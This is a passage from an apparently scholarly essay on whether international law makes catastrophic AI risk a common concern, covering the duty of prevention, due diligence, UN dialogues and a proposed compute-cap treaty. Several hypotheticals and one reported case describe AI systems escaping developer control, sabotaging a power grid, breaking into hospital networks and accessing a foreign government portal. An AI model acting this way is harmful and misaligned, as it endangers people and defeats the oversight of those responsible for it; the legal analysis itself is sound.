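China favours a larger UN role. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, described AI governance as "a common task faced by all countries in the world". The initiative also insisted on respect for national sovereignty, which the 1992 conventions likewise combined with common concern. But Chinese diplomacy at the UN has concentrated on capacity-building, which means helping developing countries acquire the skills, computing power and rules they need to use AI.

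The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the statements made there and finds little common understanding of the problem. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights. Many participants asked for coordination but said little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The recurring theme was universal access to the technology.

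Written submissions before the meeting showed a similar division. More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent comments, and IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is awkward for international law because custom depends mainly on the practice and beliefs of governments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that any future agreement must prioritise safety, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), but his words do not count as the view of any state.

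### What scholars propose

*Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind* (Khong and Su Wai Mon, 2023) is about sharing benefits. It proposes treating the basic components of AI as a common heritage, so that intellectual property rights do not stop people from building new applications, and discusses open access and open data licences as possible tools. If owners are willing, the proposal needs little from international law, because a company can use such a licence without a treaty. Overriding the rights of unwilling owners would be much harder, because members of the World Trade Organization have promised to protect copyright and patents.

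A different argument covers both benefits and risks by treating scientific and technical progress as a "common global interest" (Schwamborn, 2024, *The Responsibility to and for Progress in International Law*). The responsibility *to* progress requires states to create the conditions in which science can advance, and the responsibility *for* progress requires them to manage the consequences. Schwamborn points out that states did both when railways spread in the nineteenth century. They opened their economies to the new industry, regulated steam engines and liability for accidents, and created international organisations to set common standards.

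Schwamborn believes that this responsibility is already legally binding. In a shorter version published on Völkerrechtsblog, *The “Responsibility to and for Progress” in International Law*, he relies on the UN Charter and human rights. Article 55 of the Charter commits the UN to promote economic and social progress, and in Article 56 the members pledge to help achieve this. Since almost every state is a party to the Charter, the argument would avoid most of the problem of consent.

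But the Charter does not mention scientific or technical progress, as Schwamborn accepts, and he relies instead largely on General Assembly declarations, which are not binding in themselves. His human rights argument depends partly on the right to benefit from science in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the United States has signed but not ratified. The balance he describes also leaves governments so much freedom that one could cite it to justify pausing AI development and another to justify subsidizing faster development. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a narrower argument, deriving a duty to cooperate from the precautionary principle, under which states should act against severe risks without waiting for conclusive evidence.

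*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, mainly concerns treaty design. A framework convention sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols, as the Framework Convention on Climate Change did with the Kyoto Protocol. Villalobos and Maas think this could suit AI because the technology changes quickly. They warn that many framework conventions have been ineffective, so they recommend combining a wide scope with specific, enforceable obligations on issues where states already agree. A common concern clause would fit naturally in the preamble to such a convention, though it would not bind non-parties.

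### How AI compares with climate, biodiversity and the seabed

Advanced AI shares some features with each of the three regimes, but the features it shares with one often set it apart from another.

| Feature | Climate | Biodiversity | Deep seabed | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects across borders | Emissions anywhere add to warming everywhere | Often local, though losses can affect food and medicine elsewhere | Sediment can drift beyond a mining site | Some harms could spread worldwide; many stay local |
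| Where the causes lie | In every state, though a few emit most | Mainly inside states | Outside all states, but few can mine | Inside the few states that host leading developers |
| Whether one state can defeat the efforts of others | Rarely; its emissions add to a total | Yes, for a species found only there | Partly, by taking the best sites | Possibly, by letting one dangerous system spread |
| Shared resource | The climate system | Species, under national sovereignty | Minerals that no state owns | None that is obvious |
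| Private actors | Very many companies and households | Many farmers, loggers and companies | A few contractors | A few large companies |
| Military value | Incidental | Little | Little | High |
| Benefits that states want to keep | Cheap energy | Land and genetic resources | Metals | Growth and a technological lead |

Only some AI harms cross borders. If a welfare office uses a faulty model to refuse claims, the victims live in that country and its courts can deal with the matter. If a model helps a terrorist group design a pathogen, the victims could be anywhere. Calling AI as a whole a common concern would cover both cases, and would invite the doubts some members of the International Law Commission had about applying the phrase to air pollution between two neighbouring states. A narrower clause could avoid this. The biodiversity convention's common concern clause covers only *conservation*,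 and a clause on AI could similarly cover only the prevention of catastrophic harm.

Agreement should be easier to reach because AI development is concentrated in a few countries. Similarly, a limited number of companies made most of the chemicals that depleted the ozone layer, and Chesterman considers the Montreal Protocol of 1987 arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. (The ozone treaties never used the phrase "common concern", so a regime can succeed without it.) But when there are few producers, each one's participation matters more. A climate agreement is still useful without a minor emitter, whereas an AI agreement without the United States or China would leave out many of the leading developers.

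Some people argue that one reckless state could undo everyone else's work. Whether it could depends on how large that state's own risk is. Suppose, for illustration, that ten states each have a 1% chance of causing a global disaster with AI in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If nine of the states then reduce their own risk to 0.1% and the tenth does nothing, the total falls to about 1.9%. The nine have removed four-fifths of the danger, so their efforts were worthwhile, but the tenth state now accounts for more than half of what remains. If the tenth state's risk were 10% from the start, the total would stay at or above 10% however much the others reduced theirs.

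The argument is stronger where a single act makes a danger permanent. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it works, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall every copy. If the model turns out to be useful for making weapons, other developers could no longer stop that ability from spreading by holding back their own models. The extinction of a species that lives in only one country is a closer comparison than climate change, because that country alone can cause it, while no single coal-fired power station makes everyone else's emission cuts pointless.

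AI resembles the deep seabed least in whether there is a shared resource. Seabed nodules lie outside every state, and a nodule that one company takes is lost to everyone else. A company pays to make a trained model, usually within the territory of a state that can tax and regulate it, and an algorithm remains available after someone copies it. The common heritage rules against appropriation therefore have nothing obvious to protect. There is a reasonable moral argument that humanity has some claim to share in the gains, because models learned from text and images that millions of people produced, but much of that material already has individual owners under copyright law.

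Private companies matter in every regime, but they rarely have as much influence as the leading AI developers. Chesterman points out that these developers make many of the important decisions about what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. In his review of a 2025 book by Maas, he objects to its frequent references to what "we" should do about AI, because the word obscures the fact that governments, companies and international institutions have different powers and may have little incentive to work towards a common goal. The same criticism applies to "humankind" in the phrase "common concern of humankind". Still, governments have considerable power over markets, infrastructure, computing inputs and the companies themselves. A duty on states could therefore reach private developers, although companies might move to a country with weaker rules.

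AI's military value may be the greatest obstacle to treating its risks as a common concern. Both UN resolutions on AI exclude military uses, and negotiators made the exclusion in the second stricter during drafting. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a June draft, noted only that the Global Digital Compact concerned the non-military domain. By 17 July, another draft applied the limit to the resolution itself and to the activities of the panel and the dialogue. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. The Framework Convention on Climate Change has no comparable exclusion. The same general-purpose model can write commercial software or look for weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks, so a military exemption could cover the most dangerous systems.

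Governments also want to keep the benefits of AI, so their incentives differ from those in climate policy. A state that refuses to cut emissions saves money, but one that refuses to restrain its AI developers might also gain a lasting economic or military lead over states that restrain theirs. However, a country that lost control of a powerful system would probably be among the first to suffer, which gives even a determined competitor a selfish reason to take precautions. Major emitters face a less direct penalty for their own emissions.

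### Which label fits which part

"Common concern of humankind" fits the risk of severe harm that could start in one state and threaten the rest, such as a pandemic caused with the help of AI or a system that its developers could no longer control. Such risks would meet Cottier's threshold, and the label would also leave governments in charge of their own AI industries. A common concern clause does not require certainty that catastrophic harm will happen, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, told journalists that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause such harm (Business Standard, 2026).

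The first objection to using the label is that there is no agreement about the problem. Chesterman calls climate change a slow crisis with a fairly clear scientific consensus, and AI a fast-moving challenge with none. Governments that doubt the danger may suspect that others want to slow them down. Developing countries have a particular reason for caution, because states with advanced AI industries could invoke humanity's interest in safety to deny them chips or models. These objections support a narrow clause that clearly describes the harm. They are less persuasive against having any clause, since states recognised climate change as a common concern in 1988, before its scale was well established.

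Common heritage fits a much smaller part of the problem. It could describe datasets and research tools that their owners have already made open, or a computing centre that many countries fund and agree to share. It would give poorer countries a claim to benefits that otherwise depend on the generosity of companies. But it describes privately developed models poorly, and governments have fought over this kind of claim before. They stopped treating crop seeds as a freely available heritage when the countries that supplied the seeds objected. With AI, the richer countries that host the developers would resist.

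Treating the same model as both common heritage and a common concern would also cause a conflict, because the first is a reason to give everyone access and the second may be a reason to restrict it. Khong and Su Wai Mon's proposal makes sense for a dataset of crop diseases, but for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, open access could increase the risk that a common concern clause was meant to reduce. A government that supported both labels would need a test, probably based on a model's dangerous capabilities, to decide when to restrict access.

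The UN's wording on AI is closest to "province of all mankind", the Outer Space Treaty's label for the exploration and use of space. Like that label, phrases such as "for the benefit of all" and "for the benefit of humanity" describe how states should carry out an activity. This approach suits AI research reasonably well, because it involves no claim to own models and leaves participation open to every country. Governments adopted the resolutions without a vote, which suggests that they find such wording easy to accept. But the precedent is discouraging, because states remained free to decide how far to share the benefits of space.

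"Global public good" is another popular term. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the Geneva dialogue, wants to make AI a global public good. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good* describes a declaration by researchers with the same aim. The phrase comes from economics and has no settled legal consequences. It also fits most AI products badly, because a company can refuse access to anyone who does not pay. It fits knowledge about safety better. If a laboratory publishes a reliable way to test whether a model can help make weapons, every government can use it without leaving less for the others. The UN's advisory body used the term this way, for scientific knowledge that countries pool.

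A clause on catastrophic risk would probably be easier to agree on if governments negotiated it together with access to AI. The Framework Convention on Climate Change combined its common concern clause with promises of finance and technology for developing countries. A similar agreement on AI could offer them help with skills and computing power in return for recognising the danger, which would give the governments that spoke about access in Geneva a reason to support the clause. The United States would be harder to persuade because it already has the technology and objects to the UN's involvement.

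## What would a state outside an AI agreement owe?

A state that stayed outside an AI agreement would keep whatever duties it has under custom and the treaties it has already joined. In the climate case, the customary duties of prevention and cooperation were enough to bind non-parties. That reasoning applies only partly to AI. A government may not knowingly tolerate AI attacks launched from its territory against other countries, and it probably has to investigate the risk of a physical disaster before licensing a dangerous system. But it doesn't have to obey limits that other governments have agreed among themselves.

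### Does the duty of prevention reach harm from AI?

The duty to prevent environmental harm goes back to a case about naval mines. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment. It did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it inferred that Albania must have known about them and held that it should have warned the ships. The Court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts "contrary to the rights of other States". It later derived the duty to prevent environmental harm from this principle, and in 2025 it cited *Corfu Channel* as the principle's origin.

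The duty in *Corfu Channel* applies whether the danger is a mine or a computer program. If a criminal group in the imaginary state of Arvenia uses an AI system to attack hospitals in Belmora, and Arvenia's government knows about it, the government must do what it reasonably can to stop the attack. But the duty is harder to apply to less specific dangers, because it covers only what a state "knowingly" allows on its territory. Albania knew of a particular minefield, whereas a government that licenses a powerful model usually knows only that someone might misuse it or that it might behave in unexpected ways. The environmental duty of prevention applies earlier, when there is a risk but no known threat.

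The fullest account of that earlier duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Governments never turned the articles into a treaty, but courts and lawyers often cite them. The articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences". The Commission added this condition to keep the subject manageable by excluding harm from monetary, social and economic policies. The activity must itself have a physical quality, and the harm must result from that quality.

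The commentary illustrates the condition with a stockpile of weapons. The stockpile carries a risk of "disastrous misadventure" because explosives can blow up by accident. An attack with the weapons, however, would not be a physical consequence of storing them, because storage does not in itself lead to use in war.

AI harms fall on both sides of this line. If a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, the harm depends on a human decision, much as it does when stored weapons are used in war. A system that escapes its developer's control and sabotages a foreign power grid looks more like the accident, though a lawyer could object that software has no physical quality like that of explosives. Stealing government files or disrupting a bank would probably fall outside the articles. But the Commission limited its project for practical reasons and did not claim that customary law has the same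 limits.

The better evidence against a wide duty comes from cyberspace, where governments have argued about the same extension for over a decade. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, but presented this as a voluntary norm. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have since said that due diligence is a legal obligation in cyberspace. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* needed to support a general obligation. Britain took a similar view, noting that states had called the norm non-binding.

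Both governments would probably raise the same objection to a special duty of diligence for AI. Their view matters because they host leading developers, and a claim that a duty is customary law is weak if the states it would affect most have not accepted it. The objection would not stop *Corfu Channel* from applying to a government that knew of a specific attack and did nothing.

### How certain does the risk have to be?

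The ICJ set a stringent standard for the climate partly because it considered the risk "indisputably established". No court could say the same about catastrophic risk from AI. The nearest counterpart to the UN's climate assessments is the International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts prepared under Yoshua Bengio and published in February 2026. It describes the use of AI in cyberattacks as a present problem, but records wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of advanced systems. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a law article, argues that states should act now, but acknowledges that there is no scientific consensus and that most experts who warn of catastrophe do not call it highly probable.

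Supporters of strict controls often cite surveys. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) refers to a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The question assumed that developers would succeed in building AI that outperforms people at every task. The result shows that concern is common among specialists, but it is a collection of opinions about a technology that does not yet exist, and a court would give it less weight than measurements of global warming.

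The duty of prevention does not require certainty, though. Under article 2 of the 2001 articles, a relevant risk includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". The International Law Commission looks at the combined effect of probability and magnitude. Suppose that one activity has an even chance of killing 20 people abroad, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million. The expected number of deaths is 10 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, so it would be odd to regulate only the first. (The Commission did not tell states to multiply the two figures, but the example shows why a small probability can be enough.)

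The Commission also made the test objective. A government cannot excuse itself by saying it was unaware of a danger that a properly informed observer would have known about. It must keep taking steps to identify dangerous activities within its jurisdiction, because new knowledge can reveal a risk in something that once seemed safe. The commentary mentions a reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. Similarly, an AI model that seemed harmless on release might turn out to be good at breaking into computer networks once users connect it to new tools.

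Uncertainty therefore changes what the duty requires. A government has to cut emissions once it knows they are warming the planet. If it does not know whether a new model could help make a biological weapon, it must first find out, for example by requiring tests before release. A permanent ban on research would be hard to justify with the evidence available now, but failing to investigate the risk would be equally hard to justify.

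### Cooperation beyond the environment

The climate duty to cooperate comes partly from the UN Charter and the 1970 declaration on friendly relations, neither of which is specific to the environment. The Charter's purposes include solving international problems "of an economic, social, cultural, or humanitarian character", and catastrophic risk from AI could easily count as such a problem.

The ICJ drew a narrower conclusion. It found a customary duty to cooperate *for the protection of the environment*, supported by environmental declarations and treaties that have no counterpart for AI. The 1970 declaration does mention science and technology, but says only that states "should" cooperate in that field. A general duty to cooperate on AI may well exist, but it is likely to be limited. It would make it difficult for a government to ignore every approach from other states about a serious danger,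 but would not oblige it to help set targets or reach an agreement, which the Court did require for the climate.

A duty to consult can also be derived from the duty of prevention. The Court called cooperation "intrinsically linked" to prevention. If Arvenia has to prevent a model from harming Belmora, and only Belmora knows which of its hospitals run vulnerable software, careful prevention includes talking to Belmora. This duty would be more specific than a general duty to cooperate, but it would exist only where the duty of prevention applies.

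The Chernobyl accident shows that states may be reluctant to rely on unwritten duties in an emergency. The Soviet Union was slow to tell other countries about the explosion in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The convention may have stated an existing duty more clearly, but it is at least as plausible that governments wrote it because they could not agree on what custom already required. No comparable treaty covers AI accidents.

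### What counts as diligence?

For the climate, the Court could draw on near-universal treaties and decades of practice to work out what diligence requires. AI law is younger and much less uniform. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but its threshold is generally 10^26 operations.

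Other attempts to regulate AI failed or did not last. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* reports that California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and that President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI. It describes the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention as the first binding international treaty on AI risks, but says the convention is written in general terms and does not mention extinction.

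Governments that regulate the most capable AI models tend to want developers to test them, manage the dangers and report accidents. But, as with US conservation law, a legislature may pass such a law for purely domestic reasons, so these laws are weak evidence of a new customary duty. They are more useful for working out what the existing duty of prevention requires, because the International Law Commission uses accepted international standards as a reference point for judging whether a state's measures are suitable.

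A government with weak AI laws cannot simply rely on those laws as a defence. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other warships for the Confederacy, and the United States later claimed compensation because Britain, a neutral, had not stopped them. Britain defined due diligence as the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs, while the United States wanted a standard in proportion to the danger. In 1872 the arbitrators leaned towards the American definition and criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral's obligation to amend inadequate laws. The case concerned neutrality in war, but a state harmed by an American AI system would cite it.

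A more recent example is the 1986 fire at a Sandoz warehouse, which sent toxic chemicals down the Rhine into Germany. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had not shown due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical companies. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) likewise concludes from the climate opinion that states must exercise due diligence in regulating private companies. This duty matters for AI because private companies build most of the leading models.

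### Must states already regulate AI?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI against the risk of human extinction, with or without an AI agreement. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that has expanded beyond the environment to existential risks. They combine it with states' duty under human rights law to protect the right to life, and conclude that states must protect people from very large threats such as AI even when those threats are uncertain.

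Their account of the incentives is persuasive. Each company and country gains from moving faster, so none can safely slow down alone, and waiting for proof could be fatal if there is no recovering from the first loss of control. But a good reason for having a rule does not show that the rule exists, and the legal status of precaution is less settled than their argument requires. They admit that its exact contours are still under debate.

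The climate opinion gives them only partial support. The ICJ treated precaution as part of diligent conduct under a duty it had already found. UNRIC's *Climate*, a UN information page, says the Court held that the precautionary principle "applies in full", which is a fair summary for climate change. But the Court quoted the Rio Declaration's version, which covers environmental damage and calls for states to take cost-effective measures according to their capabilities. It did not say that every technology with a chance of catastrophe, however small, triggers a duty to regulate.

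The argument also needs a threshold. The article calls the risk "non-zero", but many experiments in biology and physics also carry some risk, so a duty that began at any risk above zero would have no clear limit. The 2001 articles offer a better starting point because they require a real, if low, probability of disaster, as judged by a properly informed observer. Evidence that a model can help with a particular dangerous task would meet that test more easily than a general forecast about superintelligence.

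Human rights law helps with the problem of consent because a state may already have accepted a relevant duty under another treaty. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, so it would have a duty to protect life even if it stayed outside an AI agreement. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said that this duty extends to reasonably foreseeable threats from private persons. China, the other leading AI power, has signed the covenant but not ratified it, so a similar argument about China would have to rely on customary human rights law.

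The United States has long maintained that its duties under the covenant extend only to people within its territory. This position matters less for a global catastrophe than for most cross-border harm, because the victims would include people in the United States. If the right to life requires safeguards against the loss of control of an AI system, the government owes them to its own population, and foreigners would benefit too. If a US system could damage only foreign hospitals, the dispute over territory would probably decide whether the covenant required any safeguards.

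A harder problem is how immediate the threat must be. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee ruled on a complaint against Australia by Torres Strait Islanders whose low-lying homes were at risk from rising seas. It found that Australia had violated their rights to family life and culture, but a majority did not find a violation of the right to life. If a documented rise in sea level was not enough to establish that violation, a similar claim about a future AI system would face serious obstacles.

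Even if the argument succeeds, states would have wide discretion over what to do. The right to life might require laws that make developers test for catastrophic dangers, but it would not by itself determine whether a government should license a particular model or how much computing power a developer may use.

### A training run outside the agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a useful test because its limits are exact. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement. No government has adopted it, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing.

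The limits count FLOP, or floating-point operations. One operation is a single sum on two numbers, such as a multiplication, and training a model takes an enormous number of them. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numerical values) and each token (a piece of text, roughly a word or part of one) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs:

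6 × 100 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 10^25 FLOP

Developers could carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to report them beforehand, hand over information including the code, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs above 10^24 would be illegal, with special exceptions. The parties would also monitor every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor. Sixteen H100s running at half their advertised speed would need about two weeks for a run of 10^22 FLOP and about 40 years for one of 10^25.

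Suppose that Belmora has joined this agreement and Arvenia has not. Arvenia licenses a company to carry out a run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had already passed that level by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, so the run's size alone is poor evidence that it will be disastrous. The size isn't reassuring either, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP could match a run of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP that used methods from three years earlier.

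In the first case, Arvenia behaves carefully. It makes the company test the model during training for skills such as hacking and weapons design, and secure it against theft. When the tests suggest a serious risk abroad, Arvenia informs Belmora and other countries, explains its safeguards and considers their comments. Under the 2001 articles, it could withhold trade secrets and information vital to its national security, so it would not have to publish the code.

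Belmora replies that the run is above 10^24 FLOP and must stop. Arvenia may refuse, because it has not accepted the cap and customary international law does not limit training. According to the International Law Commission, states that may be affected by an activity have a right to help manage the risk, but not to veto the activity. Arvenia could still breach the duty of prevention, even after notifying everyone, if the tests show that the model would give a terrorist substantial help with a pathogen and Arvenia lets the company publish it for anyone to download.

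If Arvenia licensed the run without testing and did not answer Belmora's letters, it would still breach no cap. But a state can break the duty to assess a risk even if nothing goes wrong. In 2015 the ICJ found that Costa Rica had failed to assess the environmental effects of a road along its border river before building it, although Nicaragua did not prove significant harm. The Court declared that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully but awarded Nicaragua no compensation. If the duty to assess extends to AI, Belmora might also obtain a declaration but no compensation.

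Arvenia would have several answers. It could deny that the duty extends to software. It could also produce a confidential assessment that had found no serious risk abroad. The duty to notify would then probably not arise, and only the less demanding duty to cooperate would apply to its silence. Belmora also could not assume that Arvenia has to prove it met its obligations. The Court placed that burden on uncooperative states outside the climate treaties, which almost every state had joined. An AI agreement between two powers and their partners would be a much weaker basis for shifting the burden.

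In a third version, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) based on Arvenia's model has broken into Belmora's hospital network and shut it down, and patients have died. Once Arvenia's government knows, *Corfu Channel* requires it to warn Belmora and do what it can to stop the agent. This duty does not depend on any state practice specific to AI.

Whether Arvenia broke the law before the attack depends on how careful it was. If it tested the model properly and could not have foreseen the attack, it may have committed no wrong. The patients' families would then have to seek compensation from the company under national law. The International Law Commission spent decades on losses that occur even when everyone takes due care, according to a United Nations introduction to its work, but the principles it completed in 2006 are not binding.

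If Arvenia had refused to test anything, Belmora would have a much better case, but it might still not receive compensation. In 2007 the Court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but awarded Bosnia no compensation for that failure because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia's intervention would have averted the killings. Belmora would similarly have to show that a proper test would probably have revealed the danger and led Arvenia to prevent the attack.

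In all three versions, Arvenia's possible duties are to investigate, to warn and consult, and to take reasonable precautions. The cap could affect what counts as reasonable precautions if most states adopted it, including those with large AI industries. A court might then treat 10^24 FLOP as an accepted standard and expect Arvenia to explain why its own safeguards were as good. Arvenia could still try to do so, and Scher and colleagues themselves describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

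### How the draft treats non-parties

The drafters know that one country outside the agreement could defeat its purpose, so they rely mainly on pressure. Only parties could own or operate the AI chips and factories that need supervision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version from If Anyone Builds It, would create a wider international agency. It would apply a "presumption of denial" to requests to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-parties. Sales of other advanced chips would need approval.

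Most of this is compatible with the consent rule. A state generally has no right to buy another country's chips, so that country may refuse to sell them, subject to any trade agreement between the two. The effect could still be severe. Scher and colleagues rely on a few firms' control of the supply of advanced chips. A non-party without a chip industry might be legally free to train a model at 10^25 FLOP but unable to get the chips to do it.

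The draft's article on "Protective Actions" goes much further. If there is credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence, parties could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber sabotage or military attacks on AI facilities. The article applies to "a Party or a non‑Party". Parties would have to keep such actions necessary and proportionate, could not use them to seize territory or overthrow a government, and would agree not to treat them as aggression.

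This last promise could not bind a non-party, and two states cannot make bombing a third lawful by agreeing that it is. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and the drafters appeal to self-defence. But Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments reject any right to strike earlier, and those that accept one usually require that an attack be imminent. Training a model is not an armed attack, and it would be very difficult to show that a particular run was about to become one. The Security Council could authorise force, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto the decision.

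The draft's method of identifying offenders is also flawed. It presumes that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, and it refers to non-parties acting "in violation of" its articles, although a state cannot violate a treaty it has not joined. Arvenia's run of 10^25 FLOP might be an ordinary commercial project, yet Belmora's treaty would treat it as an attempt to build a system capable of destroying humanity. The parties could use that presumption to guide their own decisions, but not as proof against Arvenia.

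A country that left would face similar treatment. The If Anyone Builds It version requires a withdrawing state to give a year's notice and, during that year, to remove or disable its large groups of AI chips under supervision. This requirement has a firmer legal basis, because the state accepted it on joining and must meet it before leaving. But any consent the state gave to military action after its withdrawal would not override the UN Charter. If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

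### An AI agent in an Australian government portal

In 2026 an agent developed by OpenAI, an American company, accessed an Australian government portal. We can therefore use a real case, rather than a hypothetical one, to ask what a state owes when an AI system from its territory accesses another country's government computers.

Australia would have to identify a failure by the US government, because the company's conduct is not automatically that of the United States. Under *Corfu Channel*, it would need to show that the government knew about the activity, or must have known, and did not act. This would be difficult for the period before the incident came to light, unless officials had received a specific warning. Australia could instead point to weak regulation under the wider duty of prevention, but it would meet the US objection that no such duty exists for cyber operations. California's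 law would count in the United States' favour.

Australia would also have to show significant harm, or a risk of it. The International Law Commission defines "significant" as more than detectable but less than serious or substantial, and requires an objectively measurable effect. An agent that only viewed pages would probably not have caused such harm. If it had altered benefit records or copied medical files, the harm could be significant, though not obviously physical.

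A single incident does not prove a lack of diligence, any more than one oil spill proves that a country has no shipping laws. The incident matters legally mainly because the US government can no longer claim that it could not foresee an agent reaching a foreign government's system. If the US government did not ask how the access occurred and whether the company had corrected the cause, a second, more harmful incident would be much harder to excuse.

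### What a declaration of common concern would add

If the General Assembly declared the prevention of catastrophic AI harm a common concern of humankind, the declaration would help with some of these steps more than others.

| Step | What the law offers now | What the declaration would add |
|---|---|---|
| Does prevention cover AI? | Clear for attacks a government knows about; arguable for physical disasters; disputed for other harm | An answer to the claim that AI safety is a purely domestic matter, but no wider duty |
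| Is the risk serious enough? | A low probability of disaster can suffice, but experts disagree | Evidence that governments knew of the danger and should have investigated it |
| Must states cooperate? | A thin general duty, and consultation as part of prevention | Support for extending the environmental duty to AI |
| What does diligence require? | Partial common ground on testing, managing risks and reporting incidents | Very little, unless the text names specific measures and states adopt them |
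| Does the right to life require regulation? | A plausible argument with an uncertain threshold | Some evidence that the threat is foreseeable |
| Must a non-party obey the cap? | No | Nothing |

The second row is probably the most useful. A government that voted for a declaration would find it awkward to argue later that no informed observer had seen the danger, though the declaration could not make an uncertain risk certain. Even a government that voted against it would have had notice of the danger. This effect would be greater if the declaration described particular harms, such as help with biological weapons, than if it referred to AI risk in general.

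The ICJ has already linked common concern to cooperation. It said that UN members must follow the Charter's principles, including good faith, when they address "problems of common concern, such as climate change". A declaration would make it easier to add AI to that category. But the Charter's principles apply to UN members anyway, and the Court does not seem to need a formal declaration to use the phrase. In the same opinion, it called protecting the ozone layer an issue of common concern, although the ozone treaties do not use those words.
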